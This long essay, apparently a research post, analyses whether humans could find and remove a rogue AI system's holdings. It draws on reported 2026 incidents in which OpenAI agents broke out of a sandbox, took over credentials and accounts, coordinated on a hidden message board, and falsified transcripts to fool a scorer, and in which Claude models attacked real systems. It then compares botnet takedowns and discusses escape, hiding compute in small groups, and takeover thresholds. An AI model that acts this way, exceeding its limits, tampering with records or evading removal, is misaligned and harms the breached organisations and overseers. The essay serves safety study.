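OpenAI found the connection through a separate investigation. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on the company's servers. Staff traced it to an outside storage account the agents had been using, found Hugging Face credentials there, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Until the two companies shared their findings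 on 20 July, each had only part of the list.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for intrusions into its own research environment and Hugging Face. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They had used one to relay traffic and prepare attacks and another to store data, and had only read from the other two.

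Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) describes one of the intrusions, which affected a customer of the cloud company Modal. The flaw was in the customer's code and Modal's own systems were intact, so Modal's security checks would not necessarily have revealed it. The Record's *OpenAI says rogue agent behind Hugging Face hack broke into additional services* reports 17,600 "attacker actions", which also gave investigators a lot to sort through.

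OpenAI let METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, study the agents' messages and transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

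Sharing made the agents' holdings harder to list. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Every agent that read the post then had them, including agents that OpenAI started later. Investigators who shut down only the first agent would have left other agents with the credentials.

OpenAI's technical report, released the same day, also moved the start months earlier. Agents wrote their first file to the internal server on 20 April and left their first request for help there on 12 May. The next day, one agent used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents found six such tokens and set up relays on Hugging Face's hosting service.

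One team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using the server as a message board, and advised that OpenAI did not have to stop the test. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its importance. If the people planning the sweep have never heard of an item, their inventory will omit it, even if another team has seen it.

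In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller had found signs that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts. The agents had used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May, apparently to look for weaknesses.

OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May, but researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the event went beyond what the company had described. OpenAI says the first confirmed file its agents wrote to an outside platform dates from 26 May, so Wiedermann-Moeller's finding may make the first such file 13 days earlier. Neither side found evidence that this probing was part of the July attack or led to a break-in.

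Other outsiders linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Hardly anyone visits a dormant wiki, so activity there is easy to overlook. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity.

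### What OpenAI revoked and what the agents regained

| Date | What OpenAI revoked or closed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | The agents' credentials, the compromised server and the flaw that had given them control of it | Another flaw in the rebuilt server, which agents used to reach the internet on 8 July |
| 20 July | 22 administrator accounts and 311 message-board repositories, among other things | No reported recovery |
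| 23 July | All known work by the research model and its close relatives | One more version, which staff found and shut down on 29 July |

The first of these sweeps worked for about two days. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after the agents overloaded it, and started a rebuilt one early the next morning. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. The rebuilt server had been running for less than 47 hours. Later that day the agents began a new message board, this time using folder names to write their messages.

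Capability explains this recovery better than holdings do, because the agents did not use their remaining holdings to rebuild the rest. OpenAI supplied the computers and the connection to the server, and the agents needed only enough skill to find another way through. Some of that skill may have come from the earlier episode, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board and the route to the internet were open.

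Events on 19 July fit the claim about holdings better. Six days earlier, agents had stolen the key that the server uses to sign administrator credentials. They left key material, and code for using it, in a part of the server that anyone could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the material and code and used them to make a new administrator credential. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could make new credentials whenever they wanted.

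Many of the agents from the July attack had stopped running by then. A holding can therefore outlast the agents that obtained it and be useful to other agents. A single holding can also be the source of many items on the inventory. After responders deleted 22 administrator accounts, anyone who still had a working key could have created another. OpenAI also repaired the flaws and began rebuilding the affected systems.

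OpenAI's list of its own running models was incomplete, even though the company was looking for them. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later they found another version with little traffic. OpenAI does not describe any harm from the extra version.

### Records that the agents could change

Investigators can discover many of an AI system's holdings by reading the record of what it did, if that record is accurate. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

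The agents had learned to interfere with the program that ran their commands. A transcript could then show one command while the computer ran another, or show a result that the command had not produced. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" as the result.

All the falsification that METR found was small in scale and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Still, the same technique could leave gaps in an inventory of what an AI system holds. If a transcript shows an agent listing files when it is actually opening an account, people who read the transcript won't learn about the account from it.

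An agent had to set up the technique first, and the transcript showed the preparations, so investigators who notice them can distrust whatever comes afterwards. The agents also tried to change existing transcript entries, but as of 13 July METR had found no case where they succeeded. They could edit log files on their own machines, but a separate system recorded the transcripts that METR read. Storing records where an AI system can't edit them therefore helps, even if the system can still feed false entries into them.

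The 7% figure is probably too low. An earlier scan for deception missed the falsified commands, and the later scan that found them missed at least one known case. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of the material, because a single transcript could run to many millions of tokens. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. METR noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

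OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI was describing different runs or a different set of logs.

The message board is an imperfect record too. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the machines that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed or deleted much, but cannot rule it out. Some agents also exchanged files elsewhere, including in Hugging Face datasets. When an agent's environment crashed and restarted, its transcript lost the most recent entries. METR estimates that these crashes erased the record of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

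### Anthropic's missing transcripts

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet.

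The scan missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident from the previous January. The four were:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. It then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed the package to enter a security company's database.
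- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It did so in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

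Even a single agent can leave holdings scattered across several places. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI. It tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found a free provider of disposable email addresses. A full inventory of what it held from that run would need information from the email provider, PyPI, the owners of the 15 systems and the security company.

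The first search missed the January incident because it did not cover the set that contained the transcript, not because anyone had hidden or misread it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

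The search found the known incidents again, which suggests that it can detect cases of that kind and makes a fifth one in those transcripts unlikely. This result is weaker evidence about incidents that look different or happened outside the transcripts Anthropic searched. The UK AI Security Institute had reported an incident in its own tests of Mythos 5.

An AI reviewer can also accept what it reads too readily. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine models' reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. So even a complete and unaltered record can mislead the reviewer.

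Both companies' inventories fell short mainly because there was so much material in so many places. Neither case shows an AI system building a lasting hidden position. OpenAI's agents gathered passwords, servers and storage to cheat on a test, and their activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercises. If an AI system were trying to hide its holdings, they would be even harder to inventory.

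### Estimating what two searches missed

Investigators can estimate how many holdings they have missed by checking how much two searches overlap. Ecologists call this method *capture-recapture* and use it to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. If half of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

Suppose one team searches for an AI system's holdings and finds 60. A second team, working independently, finds 50, and 30 of these are also on the first team's list. The first team therefore found 30 of the second team's 50, or 60%. If it found the same share of everything, its 60 holdings are 60% of the total, and the total is 100. As a formula:

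estimated total = first count × second count ÷ number in common = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two teams saw 80 different holdings between them (60 + 50 − 30), so an estimated 20 remain unseen.

| | Second team found it | Second team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First team found it | 30 | 30 |
| First team missed it | 20 | 20 (estimated) |

Chance makes the result imprecise. By the usual approximation, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 116, which would leave between 4 and 36 holdings unseen. The estimate also depends heavily on the overlap, and if the teams had only ten holdings in common, the estimated total would be 300.

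METR used similar reasoning to judge whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts. It took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. An early set of about 285 transcripts contained only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. In the final set of about 1,300, METR could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent.

The early check also shows how easily people can undercount the overlap. METR searched its transcripts for the writer of each of 15 messages about the attack and found the writer in only three cases, but OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. When investigators fail to recognise that two records describe the same thing, they undercount the overlap and overestimate the total. If the teams in the example failed to match ten of their 30 shared holdings, they would estimate a total of 150.

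### Holdings that neither search can see

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, so that a holding one team finds is no more likely than any other to be on the other team's list. It also assumes that each search could find any given holding.

Suppose the AI system has another 100 holdings, all in the names of helpers, which neither team can see because both work only from server logs. The teams still find 60 and 50 holdings, with 30 in common, so they still estimate a total of 100, but the true total is 200. They believe they have found 80% of the holdings when they have found 40%, and a sweep based on their list would leave 120 behind rather than the 20 they expect.

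The estimate can be far too low even if every holding can be found. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 100 easy holdings and a 10% chance of finding each of 100 difficult ones. On average, each team finds 90, with 65 in common, so the estimated total is about 125. The teams have seen 115 and expect about ten more, but 85 are missing. Most of the overlap comes from the easy holdings, so it mainly reflects how well the teams found those.

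METR's 99 out of 100 result has a similar limit. OpenAI had selected most of the final transcripts by searching for signs that an agent had used the main message board, and METR sampled messages from the same board. The result is good evidence that the transcripts cover the board, which is what METR concludes, but an agent that communicated only elsewhere could be missing from both the transcripts and the sample.

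Applying the formula to Anthropic's searches would also be falsely reassuring. The first search found three incidents and the second found the same three and one more, so the estimated total is 4 × 3 ÷ 3 = 4, with none unseen. That estimate is unreliable because the numbers are tiny and both searches relied on AI to review the company's own transcripts.

The estimate can also be too high when the searches differ too much. If one team looks mainly at bank accounts and the other mainly at servers, their lists will overlap little, however thorough the teams are. If they find 60 and 50 holdings, with only five in common, the formula gives a total of 600. Investigators who believed that figure might order a much more damaging shutdown than they needed.

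A third search based on a different kind of evidence can reveal the problem, though it takes time. Suppose a third team interviews people and follows payments, and finds 40 holdings. If the total really is 100, the first two teams should already have found about 32 of those 40, since they have found 80% of the total. If the total is 200 and the third team is equally likely to find any of them, the first two will have found only about 16 of the 40. Outside researchers did something similar for OpenAI. Without its internal logs, they found activity on other people's sites that the company had missed.

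## What botnet and crime-network takedowns show about partial removal

Nobody has yet had to remove an AI system from a large hidden position, so the closest evidence comes from attempts by police and companies to remove criminals from one. A *botnet* is a network of hijacked computers that one operator controls, usually without the owners' knowledge. Like the AI positions described above, it is spread over many machines that belong to other people, and some of its parts help to obtain the others. For several takedowns, there are records of what came back and how.

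### Emotet and the botnet that restored it

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and grew into a service for other criminals. It infected computers through Word documents attached to emails, and its operators sold access to those computers to groups that stole data or demanded ransoms. Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes Emotet's several hundred servers around the world. Different servers managed the infected computers, spread the malware to new ones, served client groups, or helped the network survive a takedown.

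In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers and redirected victims' computers to servers run by the police. They also arrested two people, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*. On 25 April, German police used Emotet's infrastructure to send out a module that uninstalled the malware.

This worked for almost ten months. In *Emotet Returns*, Duncan (2021) reports seeing no new Emotet between the weeks after the takedown and 15 November. The evening before, according to the security blog cyber.wtf (2021), computers in several TrickBot botnets were downloading a program that the blog's automatic analysis identified as Emotet. TrickBot is a separate family of malware whose operators had been among Emotet's clients. Cisco Talos observed TrickBot's servers ordering infected computers to fetch and run a new version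 of Emotet. The new Emotet was rebuilding, though it sent less spam than the old one had at full strength.

Emotet used to install TrickBot, and this time TrickBot installed Emotet. The two networks reinforced each other, although different people ran them. TrickBot had survived an attempt to disrupt it in October 2020, which Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues count among the most serious it had faced. Defenders had attacked both networks, but three months apart, and TrickBot later restored Emotet.

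A complete list of Emotet's servers would not have prevented its return, because the machines that brought it back belonged to another botnet, TrickBot. Emotet also had clients who wanted it back. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites the security firm AdvIntel, which thought the operators of Conti, a ransomware group, greatly influenced the return. Somebody also still had the source code, since the program that cyber.wtf caught seems to have been compiled just before TrickBot began to distribute it.

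### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus, which appeared in 2011, stole banking passwords. By 2014 it had infected between 500,000 and one million computers, according to estimates in Hunton's *DOJ Announces Multinational Efforts to Disrupt Gameover Zeus Botnet*. It was harder to attack than Emotet because the infected computers passed instructions to one another, leaving no central server to seize. The botnet also installed CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded money for the key. Sophos' *Operation Tovar* reports that CryptoLocker had infected more than 200,000 computers.

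CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes a botnet with numerous layers of infrastructure. The US Justice Department and its partners spent months preparing to act against all of them at once, and began the operation on 30 May 2014 under a court order. Defenders redirected the infected computers to a *sinkhole*, a server that receives their connections but gives them no criminal instructions. They also disabled the CryptoLocker ransomware, and prosecutors unsealed charges against one of the botnet's administrators.

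By July all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the defenders' server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. Internet providers and victims had reduced the number of infected computers by 31%. More than two-thirds were therefore still infected, but the criminals could not use them.

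The Justice Department was judging its own operation after only a few weeks. In eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*, Brett Stone-Gross, a researcher at a company that had helped, said nothing stopped the group from "recreating the botnet from scratch", though it would take some effort. A year later, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, called the contest "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown. But they found that the sinkhole received connections from close to 1.9 million internet addresses over six weeks at the end of 2014. One computer can appear under several addresses, so this was not a count of machines. Still, half a year after the operation, a large part of the old network was connecting to the defenders' servers.

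### Conficker

The Conficker worm, first detected in November 2008, spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. In January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the fix. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. Its creators needed to register only one of these addresses, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

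If defenders blocked each of the 250 daily addresses with 99.9% reliability, they would still miss at least one on about 22% of days (1 − 0.999^250). Security companies, researchers and the organisations that register web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to coordinate the blocking. The group made small errors twice in March 2009, and each time Conficker's creators reached some of the infected computers and updated them. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day, of which equally reliable defenders would miss about 50. It could also pass updates directly between infected computers.

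In April, Conficker's authors used the updated computers to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100 a copy, and nearly a million people bought it. Police in several countries arrested members of the sales ring in 2011. By then the authors had largely lost control of the botnet, and they later abandoned it. The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) calls the effort to keep the authors from updating the botnet "very successful" despite the errors.

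The group was much less successful at cleaning the computers, and called this its greatest failure. Nearly a million were still infected after six years. Using the sinkhole's records from 62 countries, Asghari and colleagues estimated that the number of infected computers in a typical country fell by about 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 15 years to fall to a thousand. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. In many countries, the infections disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows they depended on.

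A very large number of holdings can survive a sweep and still be useless to their owner. The computers infected with Conficker needed instructions to act, and defenders eventually stopped its creators from sending any. The computers were then like a stored file that nobody loads, except that somebody had to keep blocking the addresses used to deliver instructions so that they stayed inactive.

A machine that one intruder can no longer use is often still open to others, who may find it useful. When Asghari and colleagues compared sinkhole records for two botnets, GameOver Zeus and Conficker, about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in Conficker's records. Comparing the records day by day gave a lower figure of 6%, which is still high, since each botnet had infected only a small share of the world's computers.

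### Websites that sell attacks

Police have also repeatedly tried to close websites that sell *DDoS attacks*, which flood a victim's connection with so much traffic that it stops working. A subscription costs a few dollars to about $20 a month, and many customers are teenagers who want to disrupt an online game. These websites are the best-measured case because Vu, Kristoff and colleagues worked with the police and tracked the sites weekly before and after two waves of seizures (*Assessing the Aftermath*, 2025).

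| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return, for those that did | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on the number of attacks | A significant fall, for about six weeks at most | No clear effect |

The police had seized the services' web addresses, which are cheap to replace. Operators bought new ones, usually very similar to the old, and announced them to their customers on Telegram. Some had spares ready. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which examined an earlier round of seizures, found that one service was back among the web's million most popular sites within three days. Its operator had registered the new address six months before and left it unused, so an investigator searching for active addresses would have had little reason to notice it. Customers could log in with their old passwords.

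The return rate rose from 52% to 100%, but this may be because the less committed operators had mostly gone, rather than because operators had learned to defeat the police. Nine of the 11 services seized in May had already come back once. Of the 23 services that never returned, at least two had operators who openly gave up and advertised their source code or looked for freelance work. Operators did get quicker at putting a working site on a newly bought address, which took a median of about an hour among the nine services seized twice.

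Replacement websites did not fully restore the business lost in the December seizures. Visits to them settled at about 5,000 a day, 80–90% below the seized sites' earlier traffic. Many customers had not found the new address or no longer trusted it. The British police encouraged this distrust by setting up fake attack services that warned anyone who registered.

The number of attacks recovered anyway. One network of decoy machines recorded a fall from about 45,000 a week to 25,000, then a rise above the original level. The two largest services, which by their own figures carried out over half of all attacks, survived both waves of takedowns, and small new services replaced some of those that closed. The six-week dip may also exaggerate the takedowns' effect, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

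Vu and colleagues suggest that removing suppliers is not enough while demand persists. They cite a British campaign in 2017–18 that spent only a few thousand pounds on search ads telling people that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed level for six months while they rose elsewhere, but the benefit disappeared soon after the ads stopped.

An AI system's position could recover in either of these ways. The system might replace a server within hours but not regain the customers who paid for it. Or, if many rogue systems were competing, each might be easy to ruin while their total number stayed the same.

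### Two recent takedowns

In May 2025 Microsoft and police in several countries acted against Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that its makers rented to other criminals. They took down or blocked 2,300 web addresses and seized the control panel, according to SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt*. Trend Micro's *Lumma Stealer Returns* reports that the number of Trend Micro customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly that month and returned to its usual level during June and July. One company's customers are not a random sample, but a large and lasting fall would probably have shown up among them.

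*Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) describes Microsoft's aims as slowing the criminals' attacks, making them less effective and cutting a major source of income. Microsoft had not promised to eliminate Lumma, and by the standard it set, an interruption of a few weeks counts as a modest success.

Later that year, somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro recorded a marked decline in Lumma's activity, and many of its customers moved to rival programs. Exposing a few people seems to have done more damage than seizing 2,300 addresses, perhaps because customers feared that the police would find them too. But activity was rising again by the week of 20 October.

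The other case is Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003. Like GameOver Zeus, it had no central server, and the infected computers communicated with one another. On 31 August 2026, American and European authorities and the security company CrowdStrike exploited this design to cut more than 15,000 computers off from the operators (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). A CrowdStrike researcher called it the most complex botnet takeover the company had conducted.

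Sality had no single point of failure in its hardware, but all its computers followed the same communication rules, which gave them a shared weakness. Nobody exploited that weakness on this scale for 23 years. Nobody has yet published measurements of what followed, and CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* notes that the longer task of cleaning the infected computers has only begun.

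### When police remove people

Criminal organisations also lose members and replace them. Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarises a study by Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), who used Dutch police intelligence and arrest records from 2008 to 2012 to reconstruct a network of illegal cannabis growers. Such a network needs a chain of roles, including a coordinator, the owner of an equipment shop and a specialist who tampers with the electricity supply.

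Duijn and colleagues simulated five strategies for choosing whom to remove from a criminal network. Two targeted well-connected people, two targeted people with valuable skills or roles, and one chose people at random. After each removal, the network could fill the gap according to one of three rules. None of the strategies disrupted the network, and in some simulations it became more efficient. Their explanation is that the original network had never needed to be efficient. Losing a member forced the others to find a replacement, and the new arrangement was sometimes better than the old one.

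The simulations also favoured early action, since a recently established network was easier to disrupt than an older one. Duijn and colleagues still saw value in repeated disruption. They argued that it gradually makes a network more visible, because each search for a replacement gives the police a chance to detect it.

*The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) fitted a model to Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023. In the model, each person weighs the benefits of working with others against the risk. Under pressure, the simulated networks often broke into sparser groups, and crime sometimes increased. Arresting the people who linked different parts of the network was among the most effective strategies, but the improvement tended to be temporary. After a failed intervention, activity often surged before the network returned to normal.

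The two accounts may be compatible. A network that has to recruit leaves fresh traces, while one that splits into small groups leaves fewer connections to follow between members. An AI system that replaced its lost bank accounts would likewise have to approach new banks, but it could also stop its copies from sharing anything. However, van Elteren and colleagues' model treats lower visibility as fewer connections between members, and they did not measure how much the police could see.

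Both results come from simulations, in which the researchers choose how people react. Evidence from real arrests is less detailed but suggests the same thing. Van Elteren and colleagues describe Operation Venetic, in which British, French and Dutch police made more than 800 arrests in 2020. Within months Dutch authorities were again seizing huge quantities of drugs in Rotterdam, though seizures also depend on how hard officials look.

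*Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) examined Brazilian police raids on a child abuse forum on the dark web. Only a core of 7.4% of the forum's users shared relevant material. Police would have had to target about 60% of this core to break the connections between its members. The arrests they made did about as much damage to the network as removing people at random.

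The best way to disrupt a criminal network can depend on the scale of the attack. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on an online drug market using records of 16,847 sales. Removing the most important traders worked when the attack was large. When only a small part of the network was at risk, removing many minor participants or flooding the market with misleading signals worked better. This fits the idea of a threshold, since a partial removal that achieves little may work if defenders extend it.

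### How an AI system would differ

A botnet's operators can rebuild it even after losing all its servers. When police seized every Emotet server they could find, someone with the source code could wait ten months with no computers running before rebuilding the botnet. The operators of GameOver Zeus could also have started from scratch. An AI system with no running copy can't rebuild itself, and returns only if a person or another AI system loads a stored copy. The record of botnets therefore probably overstates an AI system's chance of recovery after a complete removal.

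The Conficker case probably understates the chance that an AI system would recover from an incomplete removal. Conficker spread to millions of computers, but they relied on the skill of a few people, so defenders could make them useless by cutting them off from those people. A machine running a complete copy of an AI system would not need outside direction. Even if it were cut off from the other copies, it could still look for work, find new machines and copy itself. The AI worms described earlier fall between these cases, because copies that use a model on another machine would be as useless as Conficker's if defenders cut that connection.

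Arrest and the fear of it would also affect an AI system differently from a crime network. Some operators of DDoS services left the market because they expected more police action, and Lumma lost customers when its alleged members lost their anonymity. Police can't imprison an AI system, and whether the threat of deletion would deter one depends on its goals. But they can arrest its human helpers or frighten them into leaving, so an AI system that relies on helpers for its accounts would be vulnerable in much the same way as Lumma was.

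The AI system's greatest disadvantage compared with a botnet is its need for powerful hardware. A botnet operator can replace a lost web address in an hour for a few dollars. To return, Emotet only needed TrickBot's computers to download a small program that almost any office computer could run. In most of the countries that Asghari and colleagues studied, roughly three-quarters of the computers infected with Conficker were on ordinary internet providers' networks, and many ran Windows XP. A million such machines could send a great deal of spam but could hardly run a capable model. An AI system would need to regain machines with enough memory and fast connections. These are scarcer, and their owners are more likely to notice an intruder.

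The disadvantage shrinks as small models improve, and it hardly applies to an agent that consists of text files and rents its model from a company. Such an agent could move almost as easily as a DDoS service changes its address, though it would have to find a company willing to serve it.

The defenders in these cases also held back. No government cut off a region's internet access to remove Emotet, and Asghari and colleagues suspect that some internet providers ignored Conficker because a botnet without an operator seemed harmless. Some providers warned their customers, but two in North America said customers repeatedly ignored the warnings or were reinfected soon after cleaning their computers. The survival of these networks therefore shows how much remains when removal has to be voluntary and cause little disruption. It is weaker evidence of what a government could remove if it treated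 the matter as an emergency.

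## Whether surviving amounts to holding power

An AI system's holdings might be impossible to stamp out and still be small, slow and harmless. The Conficker worm was still on nearly a million computers six years after it appeared, but governments carried on as usual and most people had never heard of it. Similarly, finding all two million devices in the Kimwolf network of hijacked devices would be hopeless, but together they have roughly the computing power of 40 H100 chips, which fit into five ordinary servers. That is too little to threaten a government.

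### Three thresholds

People who call an AI system's position irreversible could mean any of these:

- *Humans cannot eradicate it.* Some holdings survive every sweep that humans are willing to carry out, and the system recovers.
- *It can grow despite opposition.* Its holdings keep increasing while banks, cloud companies and police try to revoke them.
- *It can prevent humans from governing.* People can no longer make decisions about their own affairs and carry them out if the system works against them.

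The argument about redundant and mutually reinforcing holdings shows only that humans cannot eradicate the position. A position that recovers from a sweep has to grow back, but it may stop growing at its old size.

Suppose the reproduction number is 1.21 when nearly all suitable machines are free, and falls in proportion to the share that the system has already taken. It reaches one, and growth stops, when the system has about 17% of them (1 − 1/1.21). That is about 170 machines if 1,000 are suitable, or about 170,000 if a million are. The reproduction number starts at 1.21 in both cases, but a system holding 170 machines is a nuisance, while one holding 170,000 could be a serious problem.

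To keep growing, the system needs more machines that it can use. It could switch to a model that runs on cheaper hardware, or learn to break into machines it previously had to rent. It also has to grow faster than defenders' efforts against it, which will probably increase once they notice it.

An AI system's growth alone doesn't prevent humans from governing, because more servers only provide more computing power. The system also needs leverage, such as the ability to do damage that people cannot repair, or control of something they will not give up. It might gain leverage by persuading or blackmailing officials, in which case a few well-placed helpers would be more useful than thousands of servers.

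Causing damage is different from holding power. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices around the world. No government fell, because engineers could repair the computers and nothing was working against them. An AI system that could cause such an outage every week and undo the repairs would have a great deal of leverage, and might get what it wanted just by threatening to cause one.

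An AI system could also gain power without being hard to eradicate. Suppose a system runs a country's armed forces from a single datacentre. Anyone who reached the building could switch the system off, but if it had already taken an hour to arrest the government and install another, switching it off might not restore the old government.

### Does size give a rogue system away?

Contributors to online forums disagree about how much a surviving rogue system would matter. Skeptics argue that to stay relevant, it would have to improve itself as fast as the leading AI companies despite having far fewer chips. They add that the more AI labour it used, the easier it would be to detect and shut down. Others reply that rogue systems could have more skilled labour than any human organisation has ever had, and that nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. A complete defence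 might require measures that no organisation would accept, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled AI agents to compete for the same resources.

The two sides also disagree about what would happen if governments slowed AI development down. A rogue system might catch up, since it would ignore the slowdown while companies obeyed it. The skeptics answer that a world able to organise such a slowdown could also keep rogue systems short of computing power. One of their opponents agreed that this would reduce the danger, but guessed, with no supporting calculation, that powerful rogue AIs would still make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. If so, a rogue system could do harm without governing anyone, by making a useful policy fail.

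The most careful defender of the view that rogue systems are hard to eliminate points to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have survived very expensive efforts to destroy them. But the same person denies that survival would let an AI system take over or even do significant damage. To do either, it would probably need much greater capability, many more resources or an existing role somewhere like the military. Both sides' main claims could therefore be right, since humans might be able to keep rogue systems small without being able to get rid of them all.

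Suppose a rogue system has 1,000 H100s, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per week of leading investigators to its whole group.

| How the system divides 1,000 GPUs | Chance per week that investigators find a given group | Average GPUs lost per week | Memory in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 1,000 | 63% | 632 | 80 terabytes |
| Ten groups of 100 | 9.5% | 95 | 8 terabytes |
| A hundred groups of 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 0.8 terabytes |

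Small groups lose far fewer GPUs, but a group of ten GPUs cannot run a model with five terabytes of weights, which needs at least 63. The system would therefore struggle to hide well while running its best model. Small groups also can't pool their money or passwords without leaving connections for investigators to follow. They could still act together to some extent, since copies with the same weights and instructions might choose the same day without exchanging a message.

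All of this assumes that someone is looking and can recognise what they find. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The Hugging Face incident supports this. OpenAI's agents filled a message board in July, even though some staff had known about an earlier board since May.

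Investigators might also notice the activity but blame somebody else. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher quoted in Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, points out that investigators identify attackers partly by their tactics. If everybody uses AI agents with the same tactics, that clue disappears, and a rogue system's thefts could pass for those of an ordinary criminal. A larger system is easier to notice, but people may still not realise that thousands of separate crimes have a single source.

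### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

Sourbut distinguishes four types of rogue activity: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. AI systems have already done the first two, and the Hugging Face incident involved both. Full escape and infiltration remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be close.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it all the time. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year but considers the problem largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and repairing flaws. An AI system can get holdings by breaking in, but what it can do with them is a separate question.

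An AI system breaks out when it gets past the limits of its environment. OpenAI's agents did this when they reached the internet, but they still ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end their runs.

After a full escape, the system would run on hardware that its developer does not control and so cannot turn off. In Ortutay's article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes an AI system that rents outside GPUs or uses an account whose owner doesn't know it is there. In that case, he says, "there's no one to turn you off". That claim is too strong, because the GPUs' owner can still turn them off after discovering what they are running. Whether the system lasts depends on how many other machines it reaches before the owner finds out.

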